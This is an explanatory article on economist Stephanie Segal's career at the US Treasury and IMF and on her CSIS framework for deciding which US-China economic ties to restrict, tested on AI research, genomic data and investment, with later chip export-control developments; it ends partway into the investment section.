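# Stephanie Segal: From the US Treasury to Economic Security Research at CSIS

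## Education and career up to CSIS

Stephanie Segal is an American economist who worked at the US Treasury and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's economies and lends to governments short of foreign currency. She then joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. There, Segal, Reynolds and Roberts (2021) set out a procedure in *Degrees of Separation* for deciding which economic ties with China the United States should restrict, and tried it on artificial intelligence research, human genomic data and portfolio investment. Washington had been adding restrictions for several years, and they warned that without a process and criteria, its choices could look ad hoc or even work against American aims. Segal's place in the debate over technology ties with China rests mainly on this study, and her earlier work in macroeconomics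 and finance explains much of her approach.

### Degrees and posts

Segal earned her undergraduate degree at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and her master's at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. According to *Stephanie Segal*, her staff page at E3G, a climate policy organisation she later joined, she began her career at J.P. Morgan in New York. She was an analyst and then an associate in mergers and acquisitions, the part of an investment bank that values companies and advises on buying and selling them.

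The Center for Global Development, a research institute on development policy, gives the fullest list of the posts that followed. At the Treasury she was an economist in three offices: Western Hemisphere, South and Southeast Asia, and International Monetary Policy. She also served as adviser to the US executive director at the IMF, who represents the American government on the Fund's board. Later she joined the IMF's own staff as a senior economist covering emerging and advanced economies. Her last government post, which she held until 2017, was codirector of the Treasury's East Asia Office.

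That sequence implies that she worked at the Treasury twice, with the IMF staff job in between, since the profile places the IMF directly before the East Asia post and the economist jobs before that. The only date in the sequence is 2017. Her profiles don't give a starting year for any post, the years of her degrees, or the order of the three economist jobs. The Center for Global Development credits her with three decades of work in economics, finance and development, in a text that describes her CSIS fellowship in the past tense, so her career probably began in the 1990s.

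The CSIS years are easier to pin down. By 27 November 2018, when she testified before a Senate subcommittee, Segal was a senior fellow there and deputy director of the William E. Simon Chair in Political Economy. CSIS later renamed the Simon Chair its Economics Program, whose stated subject is the role of economics in foreign policy and national security. She was still a senior fellow in October 2021, when the final volume of *Degrees of Separation* came out. On 17 February 2022 she appeared before a House subcommittee as a non-resident senior associate, a looser affiliation, so her fellowship ended at some point in those four months. Her research interests at CSIS were economic competitiveness, US-China economic relations and the international financial institutions, meaning bodies such as the IMF and the World Bank. (Adam Segal, who writes on Chinese technology policy at the Council on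 Foreign Relations, is a different person.)

### What the Treasury and IMF jobs involve

The US Treasury is a finance ministry with a large international role. Economists in its regional offices track growth, inflation, public budgets, banks, and the balance of payments (the record of money flowing in and out) in particular countries. They brief senior officials and prepare them for talks with other finance ministries. The International Monetary Policy office works on the international monetary system and American policy towards the IMF. Clay Lowery, a former assistant secretary who testified alongside Segal at the U.S. Senate hearing in 2018, described the Treasury as the department that oversees American involvement in the IMF and the multilateral development banks.

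Currencies take up much of this work, particularly in East Asia. A central bank that buys dollars and sells its own money can hold its currency down, which makes the country's exports cheaper abroad. A 1988 law requires the Treasury to report to Congress on whether trading partners do this to gain an unfair advantage. A second law, signed in February 2016, added three tests and let the Treasury set the thresholds. As of 2016 these were a goods surplus with the United States above $20 billion, an overall current account surplus above 3 percent of GDP, and repeated net purchases of foreign currency worth more than 2 percent of GDP over a year. An economy that met all three faced closer analysis and talks with Washington. Economies that met two went on a monitoring list, which in April 2016 first included four East Asian economies (China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) and Germany. Segal's profiles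 name no report or negotiation that she worked on, so they give no basis for crediting her with any particular decision from those years.

An IMF country economist does similar monitoring, but on behalf of all the Fund's members and under a treaty. Segal (2018) described the process in her Senate testimony, *Multilateral Economic Institutions and U.S. Foreign Policy*. Article IV of the Fund's founding agreement requires it to monitor members' exchange rate policies and requires members to supply the information. Once a year, a team visits the country and meets the finance and monetary authorities, political leaders, businesses and civic groups. The team's report goes to the country's government and IMF management, and the Executive Board, which represents every member, then discusses it. Publication is voluntary but is now the norm.

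In the IMF's July 2018 review of China, staff rated the quality of Chinese economic data as "barely adequate", and board members pressed for a more flexible exchange rate and a larger role for market forces. The IMF cannot make China act on this advice. Segal conceded that it is always uncertain whether such advice will influence policy in China or any other country, but she thought a discussion based on facts and common indicators was valuable in itself.

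When a country wants to borrow, its government and the Fund agree on policy reforms and numerical targets for the life of the loan. The money gives the country time to adjust without resorting to harsher measures. The Fund must also judge whether the country can carry its debts, because it may not lend if it considers them unsustainable. In her House testimony, *The Role of the International Monetary Fund in a Changing Global Landscape*, Segal (2022) noted that past crises had added to the staff's duties. After the 2008 financial crisis, staff paid more attention in country reviews to banks and to damage spreading across borders. After the euro area debt crisis, the Fund introduced checks on whether its own debt projections were realistic.

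The executive director's office receives all these reports. Directors meet at the Fund's headquarters in Washington to discuss country reviews and approve loans. Their advisers do much of the preparation by reading the staff papers, questioning the country teams, consulting the government at home and drafting the director's statement. For the American office, the government at home is mainly the Treasury. Jurata (2026), a nominee for the director's post, promised senators to work closely with the Treasury to advance American interests at the Fund. The US voting share gives the post influence. In 2018 it was 16.52 percent, enough to block any change to the founding agreement, since such changes need 85 percent of the votes.

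Segal therefore knew the IMF both as an adviser working for one of the governments that judge its staff's reports and as a senior economist on the staff that writes them. Both jobs depend on setting out risks and policy aims in writing, in a common format, before anyone decides what to do. *Degrees of Separation* aims to do much the same for restrictions on China, though Segal and her co-authors do not present this as an IMF method, and the resemblance may only reflect training.

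### Economic security and the tools behind it

American officials use the term "economic security" to mean treating trade, investment, technology and supply chains as matters of national security. This matters in practice because a government can do things in the name of security that ordinary trade rules forbid. Segal and colleagues observed that the definition of national security had expanded to include economic security, which made more activities subject to security reviews. Businesses, investors and researchers could no longer take engagement with China for granted.

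When Segal testified in 2018, there was already disagreement about how broadly to define economic security. Senator Todd Young, who chaired the U.S. Senate hearing, had drafted a bill that would require each administration to send Congress a written economic security strategy, as administrations already do for national security. Jennifer Hillman, a trade law scholar at Georgetown on the same panel, welcomed the bill because she wanted economic security to be distinguished from national security. She gave the example of steel, on which the United States had promised other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) a zero tariff, then charged 25 percent and cited national security. Hillman argued that if the WTO accepted that defence, any country could use it for any product, but if the WTO refused, the Trump administration might leave the organization. WTO panels ruled against the tariffs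 in December 2022, and the United States rejected the rulings but remained a member.

Hillman's distinction has since become harder to draw. In July 2026, Browne (2026), a nominee for the Treasury's international affairs post, told senators that "economic security is national security" and counted the protection of sensitive technologies and capital flows among the department's tasks.

Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of economic ties between two countries, here the United States and China. The term covers both complete separation and the separation of a few sensitive activities, which are very different policies. For decades after the two countries normalised relations in the 1970s, American policy promoted closer ties in the belief that they served American goals. According to figures in Segal's Senate testimony, the American economy was nearly ten times the size of China's in 1980.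 By 2017 it was little more than one and a half times as large in dollar terms, and already smaller after adjusting for differences in prices. Segal treated this shift more as a probable event than as a threat, given that China has about four times as many people. But a country of that size, with a government able to direct resources towards strategic ends, could challenge the United States in technology and military power as well as in trade, and the case for separating at least some activities gained support.

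The government has two main sets of tools for the narrower kind. One is export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department administers most controls on items with both civilian and military uses. An engineer in California who shows controlled technical data to a Chinese colleague in the same laboratory may need a licence, because the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. The controls generally do not cover public information, so they are poorly suited to fields where researchers publish most of their findings.

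Some controls depend on what the item is, while others, known as end-user controls, depend on who receives it. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, even for items that could otherwise be exported without one. The department often refuses to grant these licences. It added the telecommunications company Huawei to the list in May 2019 and seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021. A listing restricts what suppliers may send to an organisation, but does not in itself stop Americans from buying its products or shares.

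The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury secretary, screens foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. It can require changes to a deal as a condition of approval, or recommend that the president block it.

Congress widened both sets of tools in August 2018 through two laws attached to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, dealt with CFIUS. Until then, the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business, so a foreign investor could take a minority stake in a start-up, get a board seat and see its technology without any review. The new law let the committee review such stakes in businesses that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data about Americans.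 It also covered some purchases of land near military sites and made notification, previously mostly voluntary, compulsory for certain deals.

The other law, the Export Control Reform Act, gave the Commerce Department's export controls a permanent legal basis. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the controls in force through emergency powers. The act also ordered the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for public comment on 14 fields that might include such technologies, such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The two laws are linked because once the Commerce Department controls an emerging technology under the export law, it counts as a critical technology for CFIUS, which can then review foreign stakes in the companies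 that make it.

Neither law covered American investment in the shares of Chinese companies. President Trump restricted some of this by executive order in November 2020, for companies that the government linked to the Chinese military. By October 2021, Washington had export controls, investment screening, sanctions lists and a number of data rules, and Segal and colleagues judged that these already went a long way towards protecting national security. But they thought there was still no agreement on what the risks were and which American aims should come first.

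## A procedure for deciding which ties with China to restrict

Work on *Degrees of Separation* began in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 was shutting down much of the world economy and relations between the United States and China were at their worst in decades. It came out in two parts. The interim report of February 2021, which Segal wrote with CSIS research associate Dylan Gerstel, reviewed what the United States had wanted from its ties with China. The final report, in October, set out the procedure.

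### What the ties were for

Segal and Gerstel began their history with President Nixon's visit to China in February 1972. The motive then was strategic, since both countries feared the Soviet Union, and trade hardly mattered. Commerce grew after the two governments established full diplomatic relations in 1979, and it became the main argument for closer ties after the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials also hoped that contact would build support inside China for human rights and democratic choice. President Carter signed a science and technology agreement that the Obama administration renewed in 2011. Later, American officials wanted China to follow global trade rules and to help with problems such as climate change and pandemics.

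Segal and Gerstel grouped these aims into six areas: geostrategy, economics, human rights and civil society, global rules and norms, global public goods (benefits no country can keep to itself, such as a stable climate), and technology and innovation.

China joined the world trading system and grew quickly, but the two governments never settled their differences over human rights or the role of the state in the economy. In *A Framework for U.S.-China Engagement*, a March 2021 commentary for CSIS, Segal pointed out that the Trump administration's 2020 trade deal committed China to import at least $200 billion more in American goods and services than it had in 2017, which would deepen the relationship. But the administration also added Chinese companies to the Entity List, banned dealings in the shares of Chinese military companies and tried to ban payment apps such as Alipay. She found it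 hard to see a strategy that covered both the trade deal and the restrictions.

The interim report's main finding was that wholesale decoupling was neither feasible nor in American interests, because China's economy had become too large and too closely tied to others. About two-thirds of all countries, including allies such as Japan, Australia and South Korea, traded more with China than with the United States, and they were unlikely to stop just because Washington did. But Segal and her colleagues also accepted that decades of engagement had failed to resolve the main tensions, and that some restrictions were justified. Business groups were moving towards a similar position. Wu reports in *US and China on path to 'inevitable' economic decoupling* that the US Chamber of Commerce and the research firm Rhodium Group expected separation to continue in some form and wanted Washington to work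 out the costs and keep it targeted.

### The four steps

The procedure applies to a specific activity, such as joint research, rather than a whole sector. Reviewers name the risk, rate the activity against American objectives, and check whether a restriction would be effective and whether it would be legal. Segal's earlier commentary described a shorter version that started with objectives. That version treated human rights and the rule of law as aims that might override others, and had no separate steps for risk or legality.

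**Naming the risk.** Reviewers start with official documents. The main one is the National Security Strategy, because it comes from the president and covers the whole government. Others include the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, the State Department's human rights reports and one-off studies such as President Biden's 100-day supply chain reviews. The reviewers use these documents to write a statement of what could go wrong politically, economically and militarily if the activity continues. Every activity then moves to the next step.

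Official documents give everyone the same starting point, but they reflect the current government's view of China. Segal and colleagues tried to stay neutral about Chinese ambitions, on which scholars disagree widely. Rush Doshi, for example, argues that Beijing wants to replace the United States as the global superpower, while Nadège Rolland sees more evidence that it wants a "partial hegemony" over the developing world. Others think the Communist Party is mainly trying to stay in power. The team conceded that they could not avoid the question, because people who see grander ambitions in China favour more defensive policies. In its interim security guidance of March 2021, the Biden administration had already singled China out as able to mount a sustained challenge to the international system, so a review that started from that guidance could not be neutral.

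**Rating and ranking objectives.** The six areas break down into 22 objectives, from preventing aggression against Taiwan to enforcing intellectual property rights. For each objective the activity affects, reviewers rate engagement with China as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. If engagement is positive or neutral for American objectives, the review stops and the activity continues. If it is negative or ambiguous, the activity goes to the effectiveness check. Segal expected the review to stop here for most economic activity, which is how the procedure would avoid a broad decoupling.

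Many important activities will help some objectives and hurt others, so the reviewers have to rank the objectives that conflict. Cooperation on pandemics, for instance, might weaken an American lead in some technology. Segal and her colleagues gave no weights or formula for this ranking. They looked at what Biden and his advisers emphasised in public and concluded that shared values and technological leadership came near the top, while climate change weighed against restrictions because it required Chinese cooperation. Another administration could rank the same objectives differently and reach a different decision about the same activity.

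One of the 22 objectives that reviewers use to decide whether to decouple also favors some decoupling from the start. The team saw that Washington was forming technical standards groups with allies and leaving China out, so it listed "accept fragmentation in data and other technical standards" as an American aim. Joint work usually needs shared data and compatible standards, so it will score badly on this objective almost by definition.

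The team disagreed over how to score economic objectives. Suppose a joint programme adds $10 billion to the American economy and $15 billion to China's. The United States should continue if it is measuring overall benefit, because it is $10 billion better off, but its net benefit is minus $5 billion because China gains more. American policy had traditionally relied on the overall measure, on the view that Chinese growth was good for the United States too, and gave little weight to which country gained more. Trump's tariffs, which imposed costs on both countries, suggested that this had changed.

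After struggling to agree, Segal and colleagues chose overall benefit "within certain constraints", which they didn't define. They expected pressure to show a net gain as well, but considered net benefit particularly hard to assess because it depends on how each country later applies an innovation. Relative gains still matter for other objectives, since a technological lead or a military advantage exists only in comparison with someone else. Reviewers therefore count Chinese gains against an activity when they score technology and defence, but not when they score growth. This division seems reasonable, although it is hard to maintain for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

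**Checking effectiveness.** A bad or doubtful rating is not enough to justify a restriction, because the restriction could make matters worse. The reviewers also need technical evidence about who leads the field, including third countries, and evidence about what allies would do. They should recommend a restriction only if they judge that it would lead to a better outcome than leaving the activity alone.

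Leadership matters because controls generally protect a lead. If American firms are well ahead, a control can deny China something it can't easily get elsewhere. If they are level or behind, the same control cuts Americans off from foreign ideas, data and talent, and makes it harder for them to see how far their competitors have got. The acting head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau warned that other countries could "backfill" a unilateral control, in which case China would get the technology anyway and American companies would lose the business. Segal and colleagues thought the restrictions on Huawei had reduced its revenue but had probably also encouraged China to develop its own chip technology, at the expense of American firms.

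Finally, reviewers apply the rule-of-law test, asking whether the activity, and any action to restrict it, complies with American law and international obligations. An export made without a required licence fails whatever its benefits, as does an unlawful restriction, however effective it might be. Reviewers may also find that a field such as data governance needs new rules.

Segal and colleagues called this the most straightforward part of the framework and perhaps the most consequential, because predictable law helps attract investment and distinguishes democracies from authoritarian states. It does seem straightforward for domestic law, but international obligations are harder to apply because a government can reject a ruling against it, as Washington did over its steel tariffs.

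### A common starting point, but subjective judgements

The procedure was meant to complement CFIUS, export controls and sanctions. The officials who run these tools would work from the same account of the risks and the same ranked objectives, which would make it easier for companies and allies to predict what Washington might restrict next.

*U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a report by Bateman (2022) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, illustrated why a procedure was needed. SenseTime and Hytera were among the Chinese technology firms that Washington had targeted most, yet no restriction applied to both. Several agencies held broad powers under vague terms such as "national security", and Bateman worried that they would overreach or work against each other.

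It is less clear whether a common procedure would produce consistent decisions. Segal and colleagues admitted that most of the judgements it requires are highly subjective, including the choice of risks, the ranking of objectives and the effects of engagement. In their discussions with officials and private experts from the United States, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, academics and business people generally favoured closer ties and worried about harm to innovation, while people with national security backgrounds were much more cautious. The researchers described the effectiveness check as more objective because it relies on technical expertise, but in their conclusions they also counted the effects of restrictions among the subjective judgements.

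Separate groups could rate the same activity and compare their answers to find out how much this matters, but the study reports no such test. Without one, the strongest argument for the procedure is that it makes people write down their reasons, so two agencies that disagree can at least see whether they differ over the risk, the ranking or the likely response of allies.

The inputs also go out of date. The team based its objectives for 2021 to 2025 mostly on documents and statements from the Biden administration. As early as March 2022, when she and Reynolds presented the study, Segal said the war in Ukraine might change some of its findings about how much risk governments such as Russia's and possibly China's would take.

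### How much separation?

A procedure for judging one activity at a time doesn't determine how far a government should separate from China overall. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, raised this question in his foreword to Bateman's report. Many people in Washington told him they wanted a partial separation, but he was unsure whether that meant cutting 15 percent of technological ties or 85 percent.

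Bateman, a former Defense Department intelligence analyst, divided the debate into three camps. Restrictionists see technology ties as a contest that China is tending to win, and want to cut them dramatically before it is too late. Cooperationists think the ties mostly benefit the United States and fear an overreaction. Centrists see both drawbacks and benefits, and prefer narrow restrictions combined with large investments at home. Bateman sided with the centrists, mainly because the effects of artificial intelligence and other new technologies were still hard to judge and he thought Washington should keep its options open.

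He therefore gave priority to "offensive" measures, such as spending on research, education and more diverse supply chains. These would help American firms if markets stayed open and make a fuller separation less costly if one became necessary. Restrictions would play a supporting role. The Carnegie Endowment's *Decoupling Highlights*, a short summary of the report, recommended fine-tuning the many existing restrictions rather than dramatically adding to them. Segal and colleagues likewise concluded that American leadership would depend more on "smart offense", including openness to foreign talent, than on defence.

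The two approaches can still give different answers about the same technology. Bateman would use restrictions where China seems close to gaining a unique and lasting advantage, to allow time for American investments to produce results. But the United States may no longer have a clear lead in such a field, and restrictions would then be potentially self-defeating under the effectiveness check. Whether they would work depends largely on whether American companies still control something China needs. A country can lose its overall lead in a field but still control an essential machine or piece of software, so a check based only on who leads the field may miss a restriction that would work.

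Advocates of broader separation reject the idea of sorting activities one by one. The Aspen Institute's *CTRL ALT DEL* (2022) calls for a complete reset of China policy because, it argues, Xi Jinping exploits the rules-based order wherever this enriches and empowers China at others' expense. Its proposals include offering other countries alternatives to Chinese money and "deleting interdependence with China". Some members of Congress have gone further, arguing that because China deliberately combines its civilian and military industries, anything that strengthens its economy also strengthens its army. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer wanted to "stop everything going to China".

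If that argument is right, overall benefit is the wrong measure, because even a trade that makes Americans richer would help to pay for Chinese weapons. Few activities would then pass the objectives step. Segal and colleagues recognised that their approach was vulnerable to this argument, because officials who became convinced that China meant to displace the United States might stop believing that economic growth could be separated from security. They replied mainly that most of the world would go on trading with China, so the United States would bear the economic cost of a general separation without denying China very much.

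By 2026, at least some observers thought the argument over the total amount had become less important. After Trump's visit to Beijing that year, a contributor to Inkstick's *After the Trump-Xi Summit, What's Next for the US and China* wrote that the question was now where the two countries would decouple and where they would maintain ties. The contributor hoped that proposed joint boards on trade and investment could help decide this. Segal's procedure is meant to answer a similar question, but the boards would involve the Chinese government in the decision.

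### Would allies keep to the restrictions?

The effectiveness check depends heavily on how allies behave, and the Cold War provides a long record of that. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Members of this informal arrangement met in Paris to negotiate lists of technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses CoCom's history to assess the current controls on China.

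CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a narrow list of goods with clear military significance. This supports Segal's preference for restricting specific activities rather than whole sectors. But the list later grew. In the 1970s the Pentagon began to focus on manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, which made civilian and military uses harder to separate. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its partners to tighten controls even on ordinary personal computers.

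Enforcement also weakened during the détente of the 1970s, when members requested thousands of exceptions a year and some ignored the rules altogether. In the best-known violation, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

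The controls probably slowed the Soviet military, although their effect is hard to separate from that of an economy that was bad at absorbing foreign technology. China is much better at absorbing it, and is a far more important trading partner for the allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is also weaker. It has 42 members, including Russia, and each decides what to license.

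The main difficulty with Segal's framework is timing. Before a restriction begins, the effectiveness check tests whether allies would join it. But CoCom's members had all joined, and the trouble came later, as the list grew and competitors broke the rules. A restriction that passes the check in its first year could fail it in the tenth. Regular reviews that ended restrictions allies no longer enforced would address part of the problem, but the framework does not include them.

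Allies also need to believe that a control is about security. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. By August the administration had allowed the sales again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. An allied government that had told its own companies to give up Chinese customers for the sake of security would have had trouble explaining the reversal to them.

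## How the procedure worked on AI research, genomic data and investment

Segal and colleagues tried the procedure on three activities: joint AI research by Americans and Chinese, sharing human genomic data between the two countries, and American purchases of Chinese shares and bonds. They chose these because each involved difficult trade-offs. For each activity, they picked the seven of 22 objectives that they thought it affected most and judged whether engagement with China helped or harmed each one. A dash marks an objective they did not rate.

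| American objective | AI research | Genomic data | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Fairness in the economic relationship | – | – | Positive |
| Global financial stability | – | – | Ambiguous |
| Technological leadership | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Negative |
| Military and intelligence advantage | Negative | Negative | – |
| Ethical standards for technology | Positive | Positive | – |
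| Accepting fragmentation in data and technical standards | Negative | Negative | – |
| Human rights | Ambiguous | Negative | Ambiguous |
| Resisting authoritarianism | Ambiguous | – | Negative |
| Public health | – | Positive | – |
| Climate change | – | – | Positive |

### Joint research in AI

The team expected AI to raise productivity in most industries, but also to improve weapons and surveillance. China has a policy of turning civilian technology to military use, so an American researcher cannot easily tell where a joint project's results will end up.

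Joint research scored well on growth, because both economies gain from higher productivity, and on ethical standards, because partners must agree on some before working together. It scored badly on military advantage, because each side learns what the other can do, and on fragmentation, as almost any joint project would.

The other three ratings were ambiguous. Americans get access to Chinese data and talent and learn what Chinese laboratories can do, but their partners get much the same, so the effect on technological leadership is unclear. The effects on human rights and authoritarianism depend on how other people later use the results, which the researchers cannot control. The team prioritized values and technology, judged the overall effect ambiguous, and then asked whether a restriction would work.

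That depended partly on who led the field, and the data available in 2021 were mixed. In 2020 China received 20.7 percent of the world's citations to AI journal articles and the United States 19.8 percent, the first time China had been ahead. But the United States had far more citations to conference papers, and its companies and universities had jointly published nearly 8,000 papers between 2015 and 2019, about twice as many as those in China. Segal and colleagues thought the United States was still ahead overall, but that China and the European Union could also compete at the cutting edge. Because the US lead was not secure, controls could backfire.

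A restriction would also be hard to enforce. Much of the basic software is open source, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they move. American AI relied heavily on people from abroad, who made up about two-thirds of new AI PhDs in North America. Most recent international graduates with AI PhDs from American universities, 81.8 percent, stayed in the country. A policy that made foreign researchers feel unwelcome could do more damage than the leaks it prevented.

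Allies seemed willing to work with Washington on AI but less willing to stop working with China. The United States and Britain had signed a declaration on joint AI research in September 2020, the first of its kind for either country, and American and Canadian funding agencies had set up a partnership. But allied governments also saw the United States as a competitor, and the leaders of France and Germany explicitly refused to take sides.

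The team therefore preferred closer research ties with allies to restrictions on research with China. They called talent the "holy grail" of AI innovation and wanted the United States to keep attracting it. They wanted any necessary restrictions to apply to end users rather than technologies, as those under the Entity List already did. This makes sense for research, because the same image-recognition method can help a hospital read scans or help the police track a minority, so officials can judge the risk better by looking at the partner than at the method.

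### Research and talent since 2021

China's position in AI research has since become stronger. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China received 20.6 percent of all AI citations in 2024, Europe 19.5 percent and the United States 12.6 percent. These figures include conference papers and preprints as well as journals, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The trend is clearer among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, where the number with American authors fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 33 to 41. The United States still leads in building models, with 50 notable ones in 2025 to China's 30, but the research lead that a restriction would protect is smaller than it was when the team advised against one.

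The evidence on talent is more mixed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) went back to a dataset that the CSIS team had also used, a sample of researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 100 had first degrees from China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and American start-ups now build products on its Kimi models.

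The study could not count people who never came, and the signs there are worse. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of these top researchers working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Stanford HAI also tracks the net number of leading AI authors and inventors moving into each country. For the United States, the twelve-month average fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang point to visa delays and suspicion of Chinese scientists as reasons to leave the United States, and to better opportunities in China as a reason to stay there. The advice to keep attracting talent looks sound, but the United States is getting worse at attracting it.

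### Chips

Segal and colleagues discussed chips separately, as one of four things an AI industry needs, along with talent, data and software. Chips are easier to control than research because they are physical goods with few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips. By 2021 the US government had restricted chips more aggressively than the other three, partly by putting companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List. The team already thought restricting Huawei had probably spurred Chinese chip development.

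In October 2022 the Commerce Department went much further than its earlier controls, which had relied mainly on a list of companies. It required licences to sell anyone in China chips above certain performance thresholds or equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted how Americans could help advanced Chinese chip factories. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department tightened the thresholds to cover them. These rules restricted a technology for a whole country, an approach the team had advised against for research.

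The rules have changed several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded the China controls into the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May without formally replacing it. Feith (2026) says in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate banking committee, that this apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said such sales needed a licence. The administration had already reversed its ban on the less powerful H20 and, in December 2025, approved exports of the more capable H200.

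Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued that the controls work and that Washington should tighten them. He told senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce about 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese AI companies complained of shortages.

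Feith disputed the claim that controls push China to make its own chips. He said China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. He added that its drive for self-reliance was older than the chip rules, and that selling it more chips would only subsidise that drive.

In *Back & Forth 5*, a CSIS debate on export controls, Macchiavelli, a finance professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, made the opposite case. He cited research he had worked on with Crosignani and others, which found that American suppliers lost revenue, profits and stock market value after Washington restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers could not easily find other buyers. He also argued that controls reduce American leverage, because China has less to lose from a break with the United States if it makes its own technology.

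In their reply, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accepted that controls cost American firms sales but thought their position relative to competitors mattered more. They noted that Chinese developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips, which suggests the controls impose a cost. They added that the time gained is valuable only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate.

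Macchiavelli's evidence is better on American losses than on Chinese gains. He acknowledged that there was little or no empirical evidence on how much controls speed up Chinese innovation, and relied on examples such as the advanced chips in Huawei's 2023 phone and the success of the AI company DeepSeek. Feith's figures show that China has not replaced Nvidia, but not how much of the gap comes from the controls, since Chinese chipmakers were already behind in 2022. His best evidence of the controls' effect is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the equipment that prints the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept it out of China.

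Both sides could be right. Controls can cost American firms sales and encourage Chinese production while still leaving China years behind. This would fit what the CSIS team wrote about Huawei in 2021, although they put more weight on the cost to American firms than on the time gained.

Enforcement is a weakness whichever side is right. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. End-user controls also have gaps. The Commerce Department briefly extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm, but the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. A listed firm can therefore buy through a subsidiary again.

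Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a crackdown on overseas data centres and smuggling, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Requiring a licence for shipments to these five countries would not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, one of Feith's examples.

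Washington may also have less to offer than it did. Feith said that China had received no H200s as of April 2026, perhaps because some officials in Beijing wanted Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had ended these sales altogether. If Chinese buyers learn to do without American chips, the threat to withhold them becomes less effective, as Macchiavelli warned.

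### Genomic data

Drug developers use large collections of DNA data to find the causes of disease and design treatments. In 2021 the United States held 36.4 percent of the world's biotechnology patents and China held 7.9 percent, but the exchange of data was one-sided. Chinese companies could get American data by buying firms, as the genomics company BGI did with Complete Genomics in 2013, or by offering cheap testing to American hospitals and laboratories. At least 76 Chinese companies were accredited to operate in the American health market. A foreign organisation that wanted Chinese data needed a Chinese partner and government approval, and had to share any resulting intellectual property.

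Removing names from genomic data doesn't make it anonymous, because DNA itself can identify a person. According to Human Rights Watch, the Chinese government had already used DNA to identify Uyghurs. Segal and colleagues therefore rated the effect on human rights as negative for genomic data but only ambiguous for AI research. They favoured sharing less data with China and more with allies, and preferred incentives to formal restrictions, but they expected coordination to be difficult because the European Union had strict privacy rules and the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

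The US government has since imposed formal restrictions. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars commercial deals that would give China or five other countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, even with the names removed. The rule does not cover most research collaborations that involve no payment. In the same month, the National Institutes of Health stopped institutions in those countries from using its controlled-access databases. The Justice Department rule is still targeted in Segal's sense, because it applies only to particular kinds of data and transaction, but it relies on prohibition, whereas her team had hoped incentives would be enough.

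### Investment in Chinese companies

American investors held about $1.2 trillion of Chinese securities at the end of 2020. The team thought this investment helped growth and could help pay for China's move away from fossil fuels, but also financed technological rivals and strengthened the Chinese state.

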